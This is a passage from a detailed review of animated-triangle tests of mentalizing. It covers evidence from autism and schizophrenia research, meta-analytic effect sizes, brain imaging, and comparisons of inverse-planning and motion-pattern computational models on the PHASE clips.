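These experiments support the view that a score partly measures how similar a viewer is to the people who made the clips. More direct evidence comes from Schuster and colleagues, who found in 2021 that viewers did slightly better when the jerk of their own movements resembled the maker's. British viewers in the 2025 study showed the same tendency, but the effect was small: their scores fell by about two points out of 100 for each standard deviation increase in the difference in jerk. Japanese viewers showed no such effect.

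Autistic viewers did not do best on clips made by autistic people in either experiment, though they should have if similarity mattered a great deal. Edey and colleagues suggest that autistic people may vary too much in how they move for one person's movements to be a good guide to another's, or that long experience with non-autistic people makes both kinds of movement familiar. In the 2025 study, the British autistic makers did vary more in jerk than the non-autistic ones, which fits the first suggestion. But their average jerk was no higher, so the study did not replicate the difference that Edey and colleagues had used to explain their results.

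A comparison across countries is harder to explain by similarity between viewers and makers. British autistic viewers scored about eight points higher on mental-state clips by Japanese autistic people than on those by British autistic people, though they seemingly had more in common with the British makers. Perhaps the Japanese makers were better at showing what they meant.

Japanese autistic viewers were more accurate than both British groups. The researchers had not predicted this and suggest that familiarity with anime, or a cultural habit of treating objects as characters, may have helped. Nobody has tested these explanations, but if either is right, a high score can come from experience with this kind of film as well as from skill at understanding people.

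A viewer's similarity to the animator therefore seems to influence scores modestly, at least in Britain. The evidence is too weak to show that it accounts for most of the differences between viewers. Still, this influence is a good reason not to treat a single animator's account of a clip as the correct interpretation, especially when comparing groups that may move differently or have grown up with different films.

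### Clips that do have an answer

Some interpretations are still better supported than others. A person who sees only random movement in the coaxing clip disagrees with its maker and with more than 99 per cent of the people who gave a definite answer. Inattention or a real difficulty is a much more likely explanation than a legitimate difference of opinion.

Simulated clips allow a stronger reply because the goals that produced the movement are known. Viewers of Ying and colleagues' clips largely agreed with one another. On average, they correctly identified an agent's programmed goal 78 per cent of the time and the relationship between the two agents (friendly, neutral or adversarial) 89 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, the most common answer was correct for 97 per cent of goals and 99 per cent of relationships. The majority answer is therefore a good guide to the programmed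 goal in clips like these, even though individual viewers often make mistakes.

Ying and colleagues also had three people play the agents, each steering a shape toward an assigned goal. Viewers' most common answer matched 96.5 per cent of those goals. A real person had each goal while the shape was moving, so the matching answers were correct in the ordinary sense.

However, all of these goals concern where things end up. An agent tries to reach a corner, move an object, get close to the other agent or stop something from happening. No agent tries to change what another believes or feels, as an agent in a theory-of-mind clip does. To make a deception clip with a known answer, a programmer would have to give one agent beliefs and the other the goal of making one of those beliefs false.

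Researchers can judge the correct interpretation of the hand-made coaxing and mocking clips only by what the maker says they show and what viewers agree they show. They can be more confident in the answers if they keep only the clips where these match, but this would also remove many of the subtle clips and make a ceiling effect more likely.

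## Whether low scores show a difficulty with other minds

Suppose a group of people describes the coaxing clip badly, judged by both its maker's script and what most viewers see. Researchers have often concluded that such a group has trouble understanding minds, and they have drawn this conclusion most often about autistic people. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Viewers have to mentalize to do well on theory-of-mind clips.
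2. The control clips require everything else that theory-of-mind clips require, such as following the movement, paying attention for half a minute and finding the words.
3. The group scores lower than other people on theory-of-mind clips but not on the controls.

If all three are true, the group has a specific difficulty with mentalizing. The argument depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure.

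### The founding studies

Uta Frith, one of the clips' makers, has argued that autism involves a core impairment in mentalizing. If so, autistic people should do badly on theory-of-mind clips in particular, and two early studies seemed to confirm this. In 2000, Abell, Happé and Frith tested 15 autistic children, whose average IQ was 74, and 15 comparison children. In 2002, Castelli and colleagues tested ten adults with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis within the autism spectrum, and ten adults without it. *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people* (Wilson, 2021) reports that the autistic group in each study gave less appropriate descriptions specifically of the theory-of-mind clips.

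Castelli and colleagues counted this description of the coaxing clip as inappropriate: "The two triangles are obviously angry with each other – they are fighting." The speaker attributed an emotion to both triangles but was mistaken about which mental states they had.

The difference between the two groups of adults was very large. Wilson measures it with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's score is from the group's average), adjusted slightly for small samples. Because g doesn't depend on a test's scale, researchers can use it to compare a test scored out of 2 with one scored out of 3. A g of −1 means that the average autistic person scored one standard deviation below the average non-autistic person. For the theory-of-mind clips in the 2002 study, g was −5.75, which would mean the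 two groups' scores hardly overlapped.

This is partly because the autistic adults' scores were unusually close together. *Discriminating autism spectrum disorders from schizophrenia by investigation of mental state attribution* (Bliksted, Ubukata and Koelkebeck, 2016) lists a standard deviation of 0.20 for them, compared with 0.42 to 0.75 in nine other groups of patients. With a more typical standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference in averages would give a g of about −2.3, assuming the comparison group's scores were as close together as the autistic adults'. That would still be very large, but ten people per group is too few for a reliable estimate.

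### What 33 papers found

Wilson's meta-analysis combined 33 papers covering 1,530 autistic and 1,569 non-autistic people. It left out the 2000 study of children because all the other samples had average-range ability. The results below allow for differences in verbal ability between the groups. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen non-autistic person would outscore a randomly chosen autistic person, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Equal performance would give 50 per cent.

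| Kind of clip | g | 95 per cent interval | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.35 | −0.51 to −0.19 | 60 per cent |
| Goal-directed | −0.35 | −0.48 to −0.22 | 60 per cent |
| Theory-of-mind | −0.62 | −0.74 to −0.50 | 67 per cent |

The premise that autistic people score lower only on theory-of-mind clips is therefore false. Early researchers could easily have missed the difference on the control clips, because a study with ten people per group would detect a g of −0.35 only about one time in ten. They would then have found a significant difference on the theory-of-mind clips but not on the control clips, which looks like a specific difficulty with other minds.

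The results still support a weaker version of the premise. The difference was larger on theory-of-mind clips than on goal-directed ones by 0.27, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.41. If the goal-directed clips require everything the theory-of-mind clips do except mentalizing, then mentalizing explains this extra difference, which is less than half of the total.

Wilson also found signs of publication bias. Smaller studies tended to report larger differences, as would happen if researchers published small studies mainly when they found a difference. Wilson therefore estimated what a study of unlimited size would show, after removing one unusually influential study. The difference on goal-directed clips shrank to −0.20, with an interval that just included zero, but theory-of-mind clips still increased the difference by 0.23. The correction reduces the overall difference much more than it reduces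 the part that seems specific to mentalizing.

An average of this size could also hide large differences among autistic people. If a fifth of them scored 1.35 standard deviations lower because of a mentalizing difficulty and the rest had no such difficulty, the average extra difference would still be 0.27. Wilson calls this kind of explanation speculative for the triangles, but cites a large study by Lombardo and colleagues that used a different approach and found mentalizing differences in only some autistic subgroups.

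### What the control clips miss

The extra difference measures mentalizing only if the kinds of clip are otherwise equally good at separating people, and they probably aren't. Random error in a test makes g smaller because it spreads out the scores without changing the averages. Among the adolescents in Andersen and colleagues' study, Cronbach's alpha for appropriateness was 0.54 for theory-of-mind clips but about 0.3 for goal-directed ones. If the same were true of the studies in the meta-analysis, a single general difficulty would produce a g about a third larger on theory-of-mind clips than on goal-directed ones (the square root of 0.54/0.3 is 1.34). A g of 0.35 on goal-directed clips would then correspond to about 0.47 on theory-of-mind clips, where Wilson found 0.62.

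A difference in reliability could therefore account for nearly half of the extra difference. This estimate is rough because the alphas come from one sample of Danish adolescents. The clips' unequal difficulty could also distort the comparison.

Autistic people may score lower on the control clips because they perceive motion differently. Wilson cites a meta-analysis by Van der Hallen and colleagues, who found a difference of −0.30 on tests of motion perception that don't involve mentalizing, which is close to the difference on the control clips. Another possibility is that some autistic people are less inclined to connect separate events into a story, which a viewer has to do to describe either a chase or a deception.

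The story explanation doesn't easily account for low scores on the random clips. Someone who doesn't look for stories should do well on these, because the correct answer is that the triangles aren't interacting. A difference in perceiving motion, or in working out what the tester wants, would more easily explain low scores on all three kinds of clip.

Theory-of-mind and goal-directed clips seem to require much the same skills. For *Judging meaning* (2020), Wilson and Dorothy Bishop had 71 autistic and 120 non-autistic adults type descriptions of nine clips. The autistic adults scored slightly lower on both kinds. Across both groups, scores on the two kinds correlated at 0.66, so they shared about 44 per cent of their variance.

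Some researchers still analyse theory-of-mind clips alone. In their 2025 study of autistic traits and social isolation, Lo and colleagues showed people four theory-of-mind clips and two goal-directed clips, but used only the theory-of-mind scores. Leaving out the goal-directed scores removes the best available check on other explanations for a low score.

### Other tests, other differences

On the Social Shapes Test, Brown, Heck and Chabris found that non-autistic adults outscored autistic adults by only 0.21 standard deviations. This is smaller than any of the differences Wilson found before correcting for publication bias. The test has no control videos, so it can't show how much of the difference reflects mentalizing.

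Tests that use people instead of shapes can give much larger differences. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Social Cognitive Measures for Adults with Autism*, Morrison, Pinkham and colleagues (2019) gave 103 autistic and 95 non-autistic adults 11 tests of social perception and understanding, none of which used animated shapes. The table shows the differences on five of these tests as Cohen's d, which is nearly the same as g in samples of this size. Positive numbers mean that non-autistic adults did better.

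| Task | Published d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what people think and mean in filmed scenes with lies and sarcasm | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Saying what a character in a short story is hinting at | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a word for the mental state shown in a photograph of eyes | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Telling a moving human figure made of dots from random dots | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Choosing the picture that completes a cartoon about someone's intention | −0.10 | −0.14 |

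The published values are too small to compare directly with Wilson's. They match the difference in averages divided by the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances, which is larger than the usual pooled standard deviation. The last column divides the difference by the pooled standard deviation instead, using the averages and standard deviations that Morrison and colleagues report.

All of these tests except the moving dots are supposed to measure theory of mind, but the group differences range from about one standard deviation to none. Whether autistic adults seem to have a difficulty therefore depends heavily on the test. The filmed scenes and the hints, which gave the largest differences, require people to follow dialogue and indirect speech. The cartoon test has no words, and the autistic adults did at least as well on it as the others.

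The filmed scenes separate the groups more, but this does not show that they measure mentalizing better, because differences in language or general ability could widen the gap. People with higher IQs tended to do better on the filmed scenes, and the autistic adults averaged 109 on an IQ test while the non-autistic adults averaged 116, although only half of the non-autistic group took it. The result for the moving dots does not fit well with the idea that autistic people perceive motion differently, but that test measured only accuracy and may have missed a difference in speed.

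If the tests measured a single ability, people who did well on one should do well on the others. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory* lists several samples in which scores on the animated triangles and the Strange Stories were not significantly correlated, including samples of 100 autistic children, 90 autistic adolescents and 80 non-autistic adults. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the Strange Stories and the photographs of eyes was only 0.09.

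These poor results don't show that the triangles test measures nothing. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to reach significance, and short tests with a lot of random error can't correlate strongly with anything. Wilson points out that mentalizing may also be a set of separate skills, so a person could be good at recognizing persuasion and bad at spotting irony. That would explain the low correlations, but it would also mean that a low score on the triangles test is weak evidence about the person's understanding of minds in general. In *What is theory of mind?*, Navarro (2022) raises the possibility that theory-of-mind tests partly measure general cognitive ability.

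Researchers could settle some of this by checking whether scores predict how people get on with others. Wilson finds limited evidence that mentalizing tests predict autistic features or everyday social skills, so it is hard to tell what a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would mean in someone's life.

### Too little attribution or too much

Research on schizophrenia raises a different problem, because a viewer can do badly by attributing either too few mental states or too many. Some psychologists think that people with paranoid delusions see intentions where there are none. Such a person might attribute many mental states to the shapes in a theory-of-mind clip, but the wrong ones, and might also attribute intentions to shapes that move at random.

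The evidence for too little attribution is much stronger. Across the studies Bliksted and colleagues reviewed, which involved 287 patients in total, people with schizophrenia used less mental-state language than healthy people when describing theory-of-mind clips, and their descriptions were often less appropriate. The studies found no overall difference in mental-state language for random clips. One found a subgroup that over-attributed mental states, but its members had marked apathy and loss of pleasure, whereas the theory would have predicted over-attribution in people with delusions.

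Patients also scored lower for intentionality on goal-directed clips in four of the six studies that used them. As with autism, this suggests that part of the difficulty is more general.

Bliksted and colleagues also ran a meta-analysis, which compared patients' scores on theory-of-mind clips with the same patients' scores on random clips, so it can't show how far patients differ from healthy people. Only one study in their review, by Lugnegård and colleagues, tested both people with schizophrenia and autistic people. The 36 people with schizophrenia scored lower on theory-of-mind clips than the 53 autistic people, and both groups scored lower than the healthy group, so a low score on these clips is evidently not specific to autism.

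*Two Sides of Theory of Mind* tested for attributing too few and too many mental states in 24 people with paranoid schizophrenia, 12 of them with acute symptoms, and 12 healthy people. On theory-of-mind clips, the patients attributed fewer mental states and described the action less accurately. Their descriptions of random clips tended to be less appropriate, but did not contain significantly more intentional language. With 12 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference.

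The paper nevertheless concludes that patients over-attribute mental states, and links this to overactivity in the temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Its direct comparisons don't support the claim of overactivity, because the area was less active in the acutely ill patients than in healthy people, and the few regions more active in patients were elsewhere.

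### What brain scans add

Brain imaging might help show whether the clips require mentalizing. In 2000, Castelli scanned six healthy adults and found that four brain areas were more active while the adults watched clips that evoked mental states. These were the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), the temporo-parietal junction, parts of the lower temporal lobe, and part of the visual cortex. Earlier studies had found activity in these areas when people attributed mental states to characters in stories or pictures.

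In the 2002 study, the ten autistic adults had less activity than the comparison group in the medial prefrontal cortex and around the temporo-parietal junction. Bliksted and colleagues report that the connection between the visual cortex and the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, also seemed weaker. Castelli and colleagues suggested that autistic people might fail to extract social meaning from what they see. This suggestion fitted the descriptions well, but it was again based on ten autistic people.

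Moessnang, Baumeister and colleagues (2020), in *Social brain activation during mentalizing in a large autism cohort*, tested the idea on 205 autistic and 189 non-autistic people aged 6 to 30, at six European sites. Participants watched the 12 clips in a scanner and sorted each into one of the three kinds. The theory-of-mind clips strongly activated the expected network in both groups. The main analysis found no difference between the groups, although the study was large enough to detect quite small effects.

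A separate analysis compared theory-of-mind clips with goal-directed ones. The autistic group had more activity in one small part of the medial prefrontal cortex, but only among participants under 18. In the main analysis, autistic people with more pronounced traits also tended to have more activity in this region. Moessnang and colleagues had expected the opposite, and the relationship was no longer significant when they left out one of the sites that contributed most to it.

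The groups barely differed in their answers either. The autistic participants sorted 83 per cent of the theory-of-mind clips correctly and the others 86 per cent, a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ in how much mental-state language they used when describing the clips on an earlier day, so there was little difference in performance for the scans to explain. The researchers had also trained everyone on practice clips before the scan, and with scores averaging 86 per cent on four clips, better viewers could not score much higher.

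Wilson considers the scans the best evidence that the clips measure mentalizing, because the clips activate much the same network as other mentalizing tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but earlier research cited in Castelli's study had also linked the four areas to perceiving the movement of living things and to monitoring oneself. Theory-of-mind clips also look different from the controls, and in the large study the activity was strongest in areas near the back of the brain that help people make sense of what they see.

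If this brain activity is a sign of mentalizing, the lack of a group difference in it may mean that autistic people's slightly lower scores elsewhere come from something else, such as how they put their interpretation into words. Alternatively, the scans may be too crude to detect a difference in how well people mentalize, in which case they are weak evidence about what causes the lower scores.

### Do the clips require mentalizing at all?

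Quesque and Rossetti concluded in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) that most of the classic tests don't require people to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a test of theory of mind, which Foulds, Khudiakova and Surtees summarise in *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* (2026). The task must involve attributing a mental state to someone else, and people must have to keep that state distinct from their own, which Quesque and Rossetti call "non-merging".

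False-belief tasks meet both criteria. A child who merged Maxi's belief with their own knowledge would say he will look in the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Foulds and colleagues used an adult version in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Some participants read that her sister then moved it to a red one, and everyone estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. In earlier work with this task, people who knew where the violin really was overestimated the chance that she would look there. Adults evidently understand false beliefs but still let their own knowledge influence their answers.

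The shape clips only partly meet the first criterion. Someone who says that the big triangle is persuading the small one has attributed a mental state to it. But a viewer who only has to sort the clips may be able to do so from how the triangles move, so multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence of mentalizing than descriptions are.

Most of the clips seem to do worse on the second criterion. In the coaxing clip, the small triangle is reluctant to go outside. A viewer could work this out by imagining being in its place, since nothing in the clip gives the viewer a belief or wish that conflicts with the triangle's. A clip in which one triangle hides and then startles the other is a better test, because the viewer knows where the first triangle is hiding and the second triangle doesn't. Even then, a viewer could score well by saying "it jumps out at him" without considering what the second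 triangle knew.

The best reply is that these criteria concern what a task requires people to do, while the clips measure what people do spontaneously. A false-belief question requires the child to think about where Maxi will look. An open question about a clip doesn't mention minds, so viewers who describe wishes and worries have brought them in unprompted. This may be closer to ordinary life, where people are rarely told to think about someone's feelings. Apperly and colleagues complain that research has concentrated on whether people have the concepts needed to understand minds and neglected how well they use them. A test that leaves people free to mentalize or not could help fill that gap.

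This reply is much more convincing for high scores than for low ones. If a clip leaves viewers free not to mention minds, someone who says "the big triangle pushes the small one until it goes outside" has done everything the task required. A tester could find out whether this viewer noticed the persuasion by asking a further question, such as why the small triangle stayed inside for so long. A viewer who answered that it was frightened would show that they could attribute that mental state, whatever their first description scored.

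## How intentions can be inferred from motion

A viewer's explanation of why the small triangle stayed inside for so long won't show how the viewer concluded from its motion that it was frightened. Researchers have two main accounts of this step. According to one, viewers map patterns of motion directly to social labels. Two shapes that travel side by side look friendly, and a shape that keeps closing in on another looks hostile, without the viewer having to consider what either shape wants.

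According to the other account, viewers infer the goals that would have produced the motion. They suppose that a shape has a particular goal, work out what a sensible agent with that goal would do in the same surroundings, and compare this with what they see. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning because the viewer reasons from actions back to a goal, the reverse of what a planner does.

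Matching patterns may involve no mentalizing at all, whereas inverse planning involves attributing at least a goal, though not necessarily a belief.

### From a path back to a goal

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes inverse planning precise. Let h be a hypothesis about the shapes' goals, such as "the large triangle is helping the small one", and let s be the trajectory, meaning the positions of all the shapes from the start of the clip to the end. Then:

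P(h | s) ∝ P(s | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the clip began. P(s | h) is the likelihood, the probability of this trajectory if the hypothesis were true. Their product is proportional to P(h | s), the probability of the hypothesis once the viewer has seen the clip. To get actual probabilities, one calculates this product for every hypothesis and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

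One way to find the likelihood is to simulate the path that shapes with those goals would take, and measure its distance, d, from the path in the clip:

P(s | h) = exp(−β × d)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The likelihood is 1 when the two paths coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they diverge. The positive constant β controls how fast it shrinks.

Suppose a small triangle is heading for a flower on the right of the screen, and a large triangle pushes it from behind. The viewer considers only "help" and "hinder" and at first thinks them equally probable. The simulated path for "help" is 1 unit away from the real one. The path for "hinder", in which the large triangle pushes the small one back, is 3 units away. With β = 1, the likelihoods are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−3) = 0.05, so the probability of "help" is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.88.

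This answer also depends on the prior and on β. If the large triangle had been a bully earlier, and the viewer gave "help" a prior of only 0.1, the same movement would raise the probability of "help" to just 0.45. With equal priors but β = 0.1, the probability would be 0.55, because the viewer would expect shapes to stray far from their best path and so would learn little from the difference.

In another version of the scene, a wall stands in front of the flower, and the small triangle can get around it only by going back to the left. The triangles move exactly as before. A helper would now push the small triangle left, so the simulated path for "help" is, say, 3 units from the real one. A hinderer would push it right, into the dead end, so the simulated path for "hinder" is only 1 unit away. The probability of "help" falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Someone who judged by the triangles' movements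 alone would have to give the same answer with and without the wall.

### A gap in the wall

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgments change in this way. They showed 16 people a dot moving through a simple maze and said it was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, behind a wall that rose from the bottom edge. The wall was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others.

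When the wall was solid, a dot that went over the top could have been heading for either corner, and people rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went over the top, people thought B was less likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with a model that calculates the likelihood step by step instead of comparing whole paths. The model assumes that the agent usually, but not always, takes the step that puts it on the shortest route to its goal. The best version also let the agent occasionally change its goal, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97.

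A much simpler rule did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. Under this rule, the dot's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The rule and the model usually agree, because an agent on the shortest path to something is also moving towards it. They disagree when the dot has just passed the wall and its latest steps fit A and B equally well. People who had seen the dot ignore the gap then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the model predicted, whereas the rule predicted about equal ratings. Trials at this stage of the path accounted for all of the rule's largest errors. These trials are much better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations, which are nearly the same for the model and the rule.

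Different tasks also required different assumptions about goals. In another experiment, people saw an alien make detours and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The version in which goals can change correlated with their predictions at only 0.54. A version in which the agent can plan a stop on the way reached 0.96, and one with a single fixed goal did no better than chance. Inverse planning is therefore a family of models. A researcher who can choose the assumptions after seeing the results will often find a model that fits, but each version makes definite predictions, and several of them failed.

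None of these versions gives the agent beliefs that could be false. Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the whole maze, so the model needs only the surroundings, the goal and the principle that agents act efficiently. This corresponds to what Gergely and Csibra call a teleological reading. Participants had also been told that the dot was an agent, so they didn't have to decide that themselves.

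### Helping as a goal about someone else's goal

In the same year, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended the model to social goals. They defined helping and hindering by what the agent gains, not by how it moves:

helper's reward = ρ × other agent's expected reward − cost of helper's own actions

When ρ is positive, the agent benefits from whatever benefits the other, so it helps. When ρ is negative, it benefits from the other's failure, so it hinders. This definition of helping covers pushing someone towards a goal, clearing the path and stepping aside, even though these actions look very different. A list of typical helping movements would have to include each of them separately.

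Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults a small and a large agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent always wanted to reach one of these. The large agent either wanted to reach one of them too or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. It could push the small agent and, in half of the 24 scenarios, a boulder. Participants judged each scenario at four points, which gave 96 judgments.

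The researchers compared the inverse planning model with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the large agent's distance from the small one and whether that distance had changed. Overall, the models' correlations with people's judgments were similar, at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue-based model, but the two models' results differed more for individual goals.

| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
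|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model did slightly better on simple goals and much worse on social ones. The cues could show that the large agent had a social goal, but often not whether it was helping or hindering. The model also generalized poorly. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, the correlation fell to 0.42.

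However, the ten cues included the small agent's distance from each goal but not whether that distance was growing or shrinking, which seems the most obvious sign of whether another agent is helping it. A pattern model with this cue would probably have done better, so the result counts more against these ten cues than against pattern models in general.

People also saw helping where the inverse planning model did not. In one scenario, the small agent is about to enter the room with the flower when the large one comes up, pushes it one step in the right direction and leaves for the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. According to the model, a helper would not have made the effort, since the small agent was nearly there. People apparently count a friendly gesture as helping even when it makes little difference, and the model does not account for this.

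### What motion patterns can explain

Later research has shown that motion patterns can explain more than the ten cues did. In 2016, Melissa Roemmele and colleagues built a classifier that predicted human performance for actions including pushing, tickling, arguing and flirting. According to *Neural Representations of Social Interactivity*, by Torabian, Pyles and colleagues, the classifier used only features of the shapes' trajectories, such as rotation and relative distance.

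In a 2025 study, Torabian and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they watched the 100 short scenes of the Triangle-COPA set. Another 79 people had described half of the scenes in their own keywords and the other half by choosing from a list. The researchers then tested whether scenes that produced similar brain activity were also alike in the shapes' speed, the distance between the shapes, or the descriptions people gave.

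Distance explained the largest share of the activity that the measures could account for in the right temporo-parietal junction and the nearby superior temporal sulcus, two areas that researchers associate with thinking about minds and seeing interactions. People's own keywords also explained a substantial share, but words for kinds of interaction, such as "help" and "competition", explained little when people had chosen them from the list. Torabian and colleagues suggest that these areas may represent the perceptual features of an interaction rather than its kind.

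This fits the pattern account but doesn't exclude inverse planning, because a viewer who infers goals also has to track the distance between the shapes. The study didn't include a model that infers goals, so it couldn't have shown that such a model explains the activity better.

### PHASE and SIMPLE

A direct comparison requires clips in which the shapes' goals are known, with enough variety that a few cues are not sufficient to identify those goals. *PHASE* (2021), by Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, introduced 500 such computer-generated clips, which Ying and colleagues later used.

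Each clip lasts 10 to 25 seconds and shows two agents, up to two movable objects, some walls and four coloured landmarks. The agents differ in size and strength, so one may be too big for an opening or too weak to move an object. An agent can see only what is in front of it. Its goal may be physical, such as taking the blue object to the red landmark, or it may be to help or hinder the other agent. At every step, a planner chooses each agent's action and a physics engine computes the result, including collisions. Viewers rated how likely people would be to act as the agents did. The simulated clips averaged 3.98 out of 5, and clips in which people had steered the agents averaged 4.06.

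Netanyahu and colleagues also built an inverse planning model called SIMPLE, for "SIMulation, Planning and Local Estimation". A hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies both agents' goals, how each feels about the other's success, and how strong each one is. There are too many combinations to simulate them all, so the model starts with 15 hypotheses. It chooses the goals in these hypotheses using a rough cue based on how close each agent or object ended up to a possible destination and how much closer it got.

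SIMPLE then simulates the whole clip under each of the 15 hypotheses and calculates the likelihood as exp(−β × d), where d is the distance between the simulated and observed positions, summed over the clip. Next, it picks a short stretch of the clip, favouring those where the simulation was least accurate, and uses the same rough cue on that stretch to propose a replacement hypothesis. The better the replacement explains the whole clip, the more likely the model is to keep it. After six rounds, the probability of a goal is the combined weight of all the hypotheses that include it.

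The model therefore uses motion patterns to decide which goals are worth considering, and simulation to decide between them.

In the 2021 study, Netanyahu and colleagues compared SIMPLE with two neural networks designed to recognise group activities. They kept 100 clips for testing, most with layouts that were not in the training clips.

| Method | Correct goals | Correct relationships |
|---|---|---|
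| Most common human answer | 97 per cent | 99 per cent |
| SIMPLE | 87 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Network that tracks individual and group activity | 41 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Network that represents relations between agents | 49 per cent | 61 per cent |

SIMPLE also predicted movement better. Given five seconds of a clip, it predicted the next five with an average error of 3.8 units, compared with about 7 for two networks designed to predict people's paths. Predicting movement is a harder test than choosing a label because a model has to get the details right.

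But SIMPLE had a large advantage, because its simulations use the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the clips. When it simulates the correct hypothesis, it can nearly recreate the clip. Neither people nor the networks had access to the planner or physics engine. Clips in which people steer the shapes would be a fairer test, since nobody knows exactly how a person plans.

### A network without goals

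Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, used the same clips to argue that people recognize social interactions from visual patterns. Their network, SocialGNN, turns each frame into a graph. Each point in the graph represents an agent or object, with its position, speed, angle and size, and a line joins two points when the agents or objects are touching. The network processes the graphs frame by frame, then classifies the relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial without representing goals or simulating anything.

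Malik and Isik trained SocialGNN on the most common answer for each clip from at least ten human viewers. On new clips similar to the training ones, it predicted people's answers more accurately than SIMPLE did. A similar network without the graph did worse, even with a list of which things were touching. On 100 clips with new layouts and goals, SIMPLE did better than SocialGNN. This would be expected if SocialGNN had learned what friendly and hostile behaviour usually looks like, while SIMPLE could calculate what it would look like in an unfamiliar setting.

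The two models succeeded on partly different clips. Malik and Isik measured how well each model's pattern of similarities between clips matched people's ratings, after removing what the other model explained. On the clips with new layouts, the remaining correlations were almost equal, at 0.34 for SocialGNN and 0.33 for SIMPLE. On the more familiar clips, they were 0.43 for SocialGNN and 0.14 for SIMPLE. Malik and Isik concluded that people probably use both kinds of process.

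Viewers often disagreed with the program's settings. In 296 clips, neither agent had the goal of helping or hindering, so Malik and Isik labelled these neutral. Viewers' most common rating was friendly for 80 of them and adversarial for 120. Most of this disagreement seems to come from how the clips were labelled. Two agents who separately want the same ball in the same place will look as if they are cooperating, and two who want it in different places will look like rivals. Netanyahu and colleagues had counted shared goals as friendly and conflicting goals as adversarial, which gave 200 friendly, 108 neutral and 192 adversarial clips. Viewers' most common ratings gave similar totals of 198, 112 and 190.

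### Two hundred judges

Ying and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026. They asked 200 people to judge ten clips each, with 20 people judging each of the 100 test clips. Participants chose each agent's goal from a list and said whether the relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial. They scored 78 per cent on goals and 89 per cent on relationships. These scores are lower than those from 2021 because they are averages across individuals, whereas the 2021 scores count only the most common answer.

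Ying and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty about each clip matched people's. If 12 of 20 people thought an agent was heading for the red landmark, a model that matched them perfectly would give this goal a probability of 0.6. The table shows how closely the models' probabilities followed the spread of human answers.

| Compared with human answers | Correlation for goals | Correlation for relationships |
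|---|---|---|
| Answers from other people | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SIMPLE | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| The three other models | below 0.6 | below 0.6 |

The correlation for goals covers 36 possible goals for each of two agents in 100 clips, or 7,200 probabilities. Most of these must be close to zero for both people and models, so a model can raise its correlation just by ruling out goals that nobody would consider. This applies to the other models too, but their correlations were still well below SIMPLE's.

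One model compared with SIMPLE used inverse planning without physics. It represented facts such as "the agent is touching the object", but not how heavy anything was or how hard an agent could push. When the agents had unrelated goals, it was good at recognising that they were neutral towards each other but identified only 35 per cent of their goals. This is the study's best evidence that physical knowledge matters, because the model otherwise resembled SIMPLE.

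Another was SocialGNN, which Ying and colleagues had retrained to predict goals as well as relationships. The last was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that Google released in 2025. In the prompt, the researchers explained what the shapes, landmarks and walls were, listed the possible goals, and asked for each agent's ten most probable goals with their probabilities.

Gemini's task was harder than SIMPLE's in some respects. It had to find the shapes in a video, while SIMPLE received their exact positions. It also had to name exactly ten goals for each agent, and the sample answer in the prompt used probabilities like 0.12 and 0.11. This may have led it to spread its probabilities more evenly than people's answers were spread, which would lower the correlation even when its first choice was right. The result shows that one vision-language model did badly with one prompt, but not whether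 it failed to detect the movement or to interpret it.

### Tug-of-war

All the models performed poorly when two agents wanted to take the same object to different places. In such clips, both agents often hold the object and pull in opposite directions. SocialGNN misclassified every one of these relationships. It often classified the agents as partners, apparently because two agents moving along with an object they are fighting over look much like two agents carrying it together.

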